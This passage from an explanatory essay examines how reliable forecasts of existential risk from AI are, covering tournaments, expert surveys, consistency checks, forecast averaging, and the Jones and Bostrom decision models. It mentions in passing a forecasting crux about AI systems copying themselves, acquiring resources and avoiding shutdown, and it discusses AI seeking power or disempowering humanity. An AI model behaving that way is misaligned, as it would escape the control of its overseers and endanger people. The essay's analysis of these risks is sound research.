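But the forecasters could settle on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring them to contribute to team discussions, and keeping team membership secret.

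In June 2021 they tested the idea on ten questions with answers due within a month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on what happened. The second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, people picked for their outstanding records on short-range questions. In the third, accuracy had no effect on who won. The first two groups were equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered plausible, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on events.

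The researchers had already used the method in August 2020 on questions that nobody can ever answer. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives each of thirteen Covid-19 policies would save. The organisers told them to imagine that each policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Without this instruction, a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an outbreak is severe. A question about P(doom | governments pause AI) needs the same precaution, since a frightening incident would make a pause more likely.

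The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But nobody knows whether the rankings were right. The forecasters doubted that banning large gatherings would help much, and some later studies supported that doubt. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

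They also predicted the total number of deaths, which could be checked. Their median for 2021 was 110,212, but the United States had recorded almost 317,000 by late September. As a group they were far too optimistic, even though they agreed about the policies. Reciprocal scoring can discourage laziness, because a careless forecaster will probably miss the other team's median. But it can't correct an error that both teams share, because a forecaster who makes the same mistake as the other team will predict its median correctly and win a prize.

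### When the median is already public

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for existential risk, though they say the gains may be modest and extend only one to five years ahead. The organisers of a large tournament on existential risk used the method later that year. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future forecasters can now easily guess what others will say by looking at the tournament's published medians.

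Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, so she reports a weighted average of her own best estimate and the answer she expects from the others. If nobody has published a figure, her own research is also her best guide to what the others will find, so she reports her honest estimate. But suppose a median of 3% has been published, her own estimate is 0.1%, and she gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. She will report 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 2.7%. If others do the same, the next tournament's median will be close to 3% and will appear to confirm the published one.

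This can happen without prizes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a respected thinker who puts the risk from some new danger at 5%. A few colleagues see this figure and choose similar ones, other people defer to them, and 5% becomes the moderate view. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead.

### Checking forecasts against each other

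We can also look for mistakes before the outcome is known by asking the same people related questions. titotal quotes a survey of college graduates whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two figures differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

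*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks of this kind for AI systems that make forecasts. The table applies four of them to forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI.

| Rule | Application to doom |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The probabilities of doom and no doom add up to 100% |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Extinction by 2050 is no more likely than extinction by 2100 |
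| P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | The chance that someone builds powerful AI, times the chance of doom if they do, equals the chance of both |
| P(A) = P(A \| B) × P(B) + P(A \| not B) × P(not B) | Today's p(doom) equals the average of what it would be after each possible result of a test |

They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. This turns the Dutch book into a matter of degree. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of a and its opposite a probability of b, the measure is

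−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is about 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, and about 0.057 for 1% and 89%. Each pair's sum is ten percentage points away from 100%, but the second inconsistency is more than five times as large because the same gap matters more when one of the probabilities is close to zero. The measure is therefore well suited to small p(doom)s.

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on several 2024 language models, using questions that had been answered by that summer. The less consistent models were generally less accurate. For all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The rule about P(A and B) had the highest correlations, from 0.69 to 0.92. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation reached 0.67 on one set of questions but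 was negative on the other. The researchers note that they tested few forecasters and that the correlation arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Consistency doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who answers 50% to everything will pass several checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Clara's six figures for doom all pass, but so would the figures she would have reached from much more optimistic beliefs. The checks are good at identifying people who haven't thought about how their answers fit together, but they can't detect a false assumption that someone applies consistently or that a whole community shares.

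### Does short-range skill carry over?

If nobody can score a p(doom) directly, its credibility may depend on whether people who forecast next year's events well also forecast distant catastrophes well. A Bayesian would ask how strongly a good short-term record counts as evidence of long-term accuracy.

Suppose an official hears one forecaster put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and another put it at 0.1%, and assumes that one of them is right. She initially trusts them equally, so her own estimate is about 5%. She then learns that the second forecaster has a far better record on short-range questions. If she were sure that this skill carries over to existential risk, she would give the second forecaster a 90% chance of being right, and if she were sure that it doesn't, she would stay at 50%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it carries over, so she gives the second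 forecaster a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% chance of being right. Her estimate of the risk falls only to about 4.3%. Even if she were certain that the skill carries over, her estimate would be about 1.1%, because the 10% chance that the first forecaster is right would still contribute one percentage point.

Forecasting skill may carry over to rare and distant events, because good forecasters combine many kinds of information and try to correct their biases, and these habits should help with any subject. But Narayanan and Kapoor reply that good habits can't produce a good forecast when there is little useful evidence. A Bayesian can agree by thinking it very unlikely that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

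The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, compares participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to be answered with their estimates of existential risk, and finds that the correlations were all close to zero. The official therefore can't choose between high and low estimates by asking which side has the better forecasters, though this doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. If skill carried over strongly and the available evidence clearly favoured one side, the more accurate participants should have leaned towards that side. They didn't, which is some evidence against strong carry-over, though 38 questions are a small sample.

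Short-range questions may also reward a habit of expecting little change. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Expecting little change will often work well over a year or two, but the two sides dispute whether it is right for AI.

A Popperian would object to the whole inference, because a forecaster's past successes don't make her next forecast probable. A follower of Deutsch would ask for an explanation of her success. If she predicts elections well because she has good polls and knows how to weigh them, that explanation gives no reason to trust her on subjects without polls. By Deutsch's rule about new knowledge, no forecasting skill can help anyone estimate p(doom).

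However, a Popperian could treat the claim that skill carries over as a conjecture and try to refute it, and a Bayesian would want to run the same test. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over five to eight years, and whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views about existential risk. If accuracy doesn't last even eight years, nobody should expect it to last until 2100. If it does, the official will have a reason to raise her 20%, but she will still have to judge how much skill at forecasting hydrogen prices and test scores carries over to forecasting extinction.

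## What have tournaments and surveys of AI risk forecasts shown?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out how people would rate the risk of human extinction after months of argument, and it offered prizes for good forecasts. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers.

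### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030 and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

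| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' extinction estimates differ by a factor of 200 for 2030, about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. This suggests they disagree partly about how soon AI will become dangerous. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people, so someone with a high p(doom) could accept even the superforecasters' figures.

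After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that cheap AI systems would be able to replace all human labour, or change the world as much, by 2070. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Part of the rise may come from the wording, because the new question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI.

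Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and they weren't a random sample of the field. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do the most good possible with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as an existential threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

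The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth of each group by this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, of whom there were only five. Superforecasters did better than the experts on this measure because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the community rather than greater knowledge about extinction.

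Few participants changed their minds, although persuading others could earn them money. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their beliefs and worried less about being proved wrong about distant events. They add that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

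That explanation may be right, but Bayesians can also fail to converge if they disagree about what the evidence means. The discussion was also sometimes poor. Some participants wrote under the institute's announcement that they had communicated mainly through comment threads with a dozen nearly anonymous teammates. One recalled that replies usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

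### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts that September. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on three standard tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

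| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

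Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than they would have been by assuming no change or by extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

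The AI experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but this does not by itself show that they deserve more trust about extinction. On average, they had given the four results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for the four results gives about 65, but that treats the results as independent evidence, when the same general progress in AI lay behind all of them.

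However, a superforecaster could admit to having badly underestimated how fast AI would improve and still disagree with the AI experts about extinction. When the superforecasters assumed that AI would match human labour by 2070, their median for extinction rose only to 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with estimates of existential risk, which weakens the argument that the low estimates are right because the best forecasters are the least worried. A commenter on the institute's announcement also challenged that argument, noting that estimates of the risk from AI by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, and on the forecasting site Metaculus were both higher than the typical superforecaster's. He admitted that these were only a few examples and that he might have noticed them because he agreed with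 them.

But the lack of correlation doesn't make 0.38% and 3% equally credible or show that the truth lies between them. A question that the institute expects to settle in 2030 may be more useful than these 38, because it is about whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

### Eight weeks with the other side

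A longer and more careful discussion might have helped if the participants disagreed because they had talked too little. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts.

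The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small change was only partly due to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

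The institute also asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below 20%. If it didn't happen, the worried group would become somewhat less worried.

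The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. No other crux would narrow it much more. The economic effects of AI and its progress in many abilities, which people often argue about, mattered little. The worried group cared most about whether researchers would learn to give AI the right goals, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that would change one group's forecasts would therefore often have little effect on the other's.

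The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. They also estimated the chance of at least one of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

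Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, as the table from the 2022 tournament suggested. The project's definition of catastrophe also made the dispute look larger. It included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of machines. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as any extremely bad outcome.

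The institute concluded that the groups also held different assumptions about the world in general. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

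A Bayesian would call these starting points different priors and would expect them to persist through eight weeks with little new evidence. A Popperian would take the result as confirmation that the percentages express general outlooks that nobody has managed to test. The two descriptions are compatible, and they explain why the institute found no single observation by 2030 that would bring the groups close together.

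### What the wording does

In the institute's own surveys, college graduates gave much lower probabilities when they answered in the form "1 in X" than when they answered in percentages. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% in percentages and 1 in 15 million in the other form.

Both formats probably distort people's answers. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may say 1%. The examples given before the "1 in X" question, such as a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president, may have made people more willing to choose a very large X.

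An employee of the institute wrote under its announcement that the format probably affected the tournament's participants much less, because most of the experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect far smaller than the one on the public could still be very large. If the format made a thousandfold difference to the superforecasters' estimate, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very improbable events from people, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

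Small changes in a question's wording also change specialists' answers. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them three versions of its extinction question in 2023. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the share of researchers who gave more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version.

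The same surveys contain a larger discrepancy about when AI will match human abilities, as AI Impacts has itself pointed out. In its survey of December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later. Yet if machines could do every task, there would seem to be few occupations left that they couldn't do.

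People may also give a probability to a danger they would never have brought up. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for framing its questions around extinction. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This suggests that many of the people behind AI Impacts' 10% figure rarely think about the subject. It doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about disinformation.

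Forecasts also depend on how "catastrophe" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, asked in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and the AI experts gave it a 0.35% chance by 2030.

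### Who answers

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, AI Impacts received 1,489 answers, of which 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%. The middle half of the survey's answers ran from 1% to 25%.

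AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. Among those who replied, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more. That share would fall to about 5% if everyone who didn't reply would have said less than 10%, and rise to about 95% if they all would have said 10% or more. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but we can't tell from the replies alone how far it is from 51%. AI Impacts also thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading companies, which have been publishing less.

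Some audiences give much higher figures than AI researchers, whose median answer in 2023 was 5%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe a talk at Harvard in March 2026 at which Soares presented his and Yudkowsky's book. The median answer among 89 people was in the 40% to 60% range before the talk and in the 60% to 80% range afterwards.

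Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who were not a random sample. They asked the audience to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, an assumption the AI researchers hadn't been asked to make. The audience also had to choose from seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

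The talk had the most effect on people who knew the least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine chose a higher probability range after the talk and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two chose a lower range and none chose a higher one. Ten people are too few to show how experts respond, and audience members may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

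Other high figures come from people chosen by campaigners. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and doesn't claim they are representative. Such interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many.

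In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers centred on about 10%. Kauk warns that these aren't independent judgements, because the models probably learned the figure from published surveys of experts. People read the same surveys, which may explain part of the agreement among their estimates.

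The institute now also runs a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel on 71% of the questions. For example, the experts think generative AI could be assisting with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. The median panel member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Such forecasts can show which experts understand the pace of AI progress, but not how dangerous AI will be.

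### Three ways to average three forecasts

When a few members of a group give very high probabilities and others give tiny ones, the group's reported forecast can depend more on which average is used than on who was asked.

Three forecasters give doom 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean, which is their sum divided by three, is 10.3%. The median, or middle forecast, is 1%. The remaining method starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). It multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

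(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.4286)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0076.

Odds of 0.0076 to 1 are a probability of about 0.75%, so a newspaper could accurately report the group's p(doom) as either 10% or less than 1%.

| The three forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.75% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 90% | 30.3% | 1% | 2.0% |

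The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried forecaster's estimate. If the most sceptical forecaster lowers her estimate a hundredfold, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by almost four fifths. The median stays the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how far the other estimates are from the middle. AI Impacts' mean of 18.3% is nearly twice its median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

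None of these averages is correct for every purpose. Someone who thinks that exactly one of the three forecasters is right, and has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean, because the laws of probability make her own credence the sum of one third of each forecast. With a credence of 10.3%, she should take a bet on doom that paid 20 to 1, but using the geometric mean would lead her to refuse it.

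The geometric mean of odds is more suitable if all three have seen much the same evidence and each has judged it imperfectly. It also fits well with Bayes' theorem, because the order of updating and averaging doesn't affect the result. If all three learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, we get 2.2% either way. With the arithmetic mean, we get about 20% if they update first and about 26% if we average first.

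The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which limit the effect of a few careless or extreme answers. On the 38 questions, the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individual participants, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. Medians help when some people guess too high and others too low, but they can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes in the same direction, such as underestimating AI's progress in mathematics or answering "1%" because the form required a percentage.

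## What should a decision-maker do who accepts the number?

Surveys and tournaments give a government several estimates of the risk and no agreed way to choose between them. If a minister picks one anyway and follows the usual rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, she also needs to know how bad a catastrophe would be, what a policy would cost, and how much the policy would change the probability.

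### One policy and two medians

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safety policy costs 1 unit and cuts the risk by a tenth. A unit can be any amount of money or welfare, as long as she measures everything in it. If the risk without the policy is p, the policy's expected net benefit is

0.1 × p × 1,000 − 1 = 100p − 1.

This is positive if p is above 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

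| Risk without the policy | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.38 | 1 | −0.62 |
| 3% | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The minister should reject the policy if she believes the superforecasters and adopt it if she believes the AI experts. If she trusts both groups equally, her own probability is 1.69%, and she should adopt the policy.

The choice between the medians affects the decision only because the break-even point lies between them. If the policy cost a tenth of a unit, it would be worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%, which both medians exceed. If it cost 10 units, the risk would have to exceed 10%, and neither median does.

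### What the policy changes

The minister can't decide from P(doom) alone, because she also has to know whether the policy lowers or raises the risk. If it raises the risk by a tenth, she loses 1.38 units at a risk of 0.38% and 4 units at a risk of 3%, so the higher she thinks the risk is, the more firmly she should oppose the policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor class restrictions on AI development as policies that raise the risk.

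A restriction could raise the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden afterwards. If people paused too early and nothing happened, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom considers many of these outcomes quite plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

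The minister may not know whether a policy would lower or raise the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. On average, she expects it to cut the risk by a fiftieth, so it is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. She should now reject it whichever median she accepts. She would learn more by studying the policy's effects than by asking more experts for their p(doom).

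### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies expected utility to the whole economy. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

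In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. They face the risk once, after ten years. His central assumptions are that the risk is 1% if they spend nothing, that no amount of money could remove more than half of it, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He ignores future generations. With these values, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

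e^(6.93s) = 423 × p × (1 − s)²,

where p is the risk if people spend nothing. The left side grows with spending because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks because people who have already given up a lot of consumption find it harder to give up more.

| Risk if people spend nothing | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.38% | 5.3% |
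| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 3% | 27% |

The figures for 0.38% and 3% come from putting the tournament's medians into Jones's equation, and he didn't calculate them himself. They are only illustrations, because the medians cover the years to 2100, while his equation assumes the risk arrives within a decade. The equation gives zero spending when the risk is below about 0.24%. Above that, spending rises quickly, reaching about $13,000 a year per American at 1%.

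The results also depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which Jones has no measurement of. If spending a year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. To allow for such doubts, he ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. So a minister who accepts a p(doom) of 1% still has to judge whether researchers could use the money well, and she has about as little evidence for that as for the 1%.

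His central estimate, however, leaves out people not yet born. When he counts one future generation the size of the present population, optimal spending at a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### When to stop

In that paper Jones assumes that somebody will build powerful AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should use it at all. In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like and then switch it off for good.

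If every 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being (log utility), then under Jones's assumptions a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption, and each year of AI adds 0.1. In the first year, AI makes life about 1.7% better, which outweighs the 1% risk of extinction. After forty years, a year of life is worth 10, and another year of AI would improve it by only 1%. That equals the risk, so people switch the AI off. By then they are about fifty times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones called this willingness to risk extinction surprising in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

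If the risk is 1% a year, people should run the AI for forty years. If it were 2%, they should never switch the AI on, because even the first year's gain of 1.7% would be too small to justify the risk.

The answer also depends on how much people value great wealth. Tom Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, describes versions in which extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer. In one of them, the value of a year of life never reaches 7, however rich people become. Somebody with these preferences shouldn't take even a one-off risk of 1 in 7 for unlimited wealth. But Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also help them live longer, because they would then gain years of life as well as consumption.

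### When to launch

Bostrom's paper is about that prize. His comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery starts from the fact that everyone alive today will die of something. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

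(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table, from the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long people should wait to maximize their life expectancy.

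| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 1% | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | no wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. The waiting times come from weighing the reduction in risk from each further year's delay against the deaths during that year. About 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in each year of delay and miss the launch. If the risk falls by 10% each year, the reduction outweighs this loss while the risk is above about 19%, and people should launch once it drops below that.

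In Bostrom's model, launching AI at once is usually best whether p(doom) is 1% or 5%. Under Jones's central assumptions, a 1% risk justifies spending almost a sixth of GDP on safety. The two results are compatible, because Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer and Bostrom asks how long to wait for it. But a newspaper could cite the same 1% to argue either for spending heavily on safety or for launching AI quickly.

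Bostrom's result depends on counting only people alive now. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, extinction would eliminate 100,000 years of future life per person now alive. The 1,360 years that each of them stands to gain would then justify a risk of only about 1.3%, instead of 97%. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely.

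The 97% limit is also an average, so it doesn't show who gains and who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also mean the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch would pass the simple calculation even if it were certain to kill 96% of people, provided the survivors gained 1,400 years each, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept such a launch. In his later models, extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and he discusses giving more weight to the worst off, which he thinks mostly favours launching sooner.

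Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He tentatively advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then, once researchers can test the actual system, pausing briefly before using it widely. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to ignore such caveats and quote it in favour of going faster. The reply was that a view about the interests of living people can be one part of a more complete ethical view and is worth working out separately.

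### Pascal's mugging

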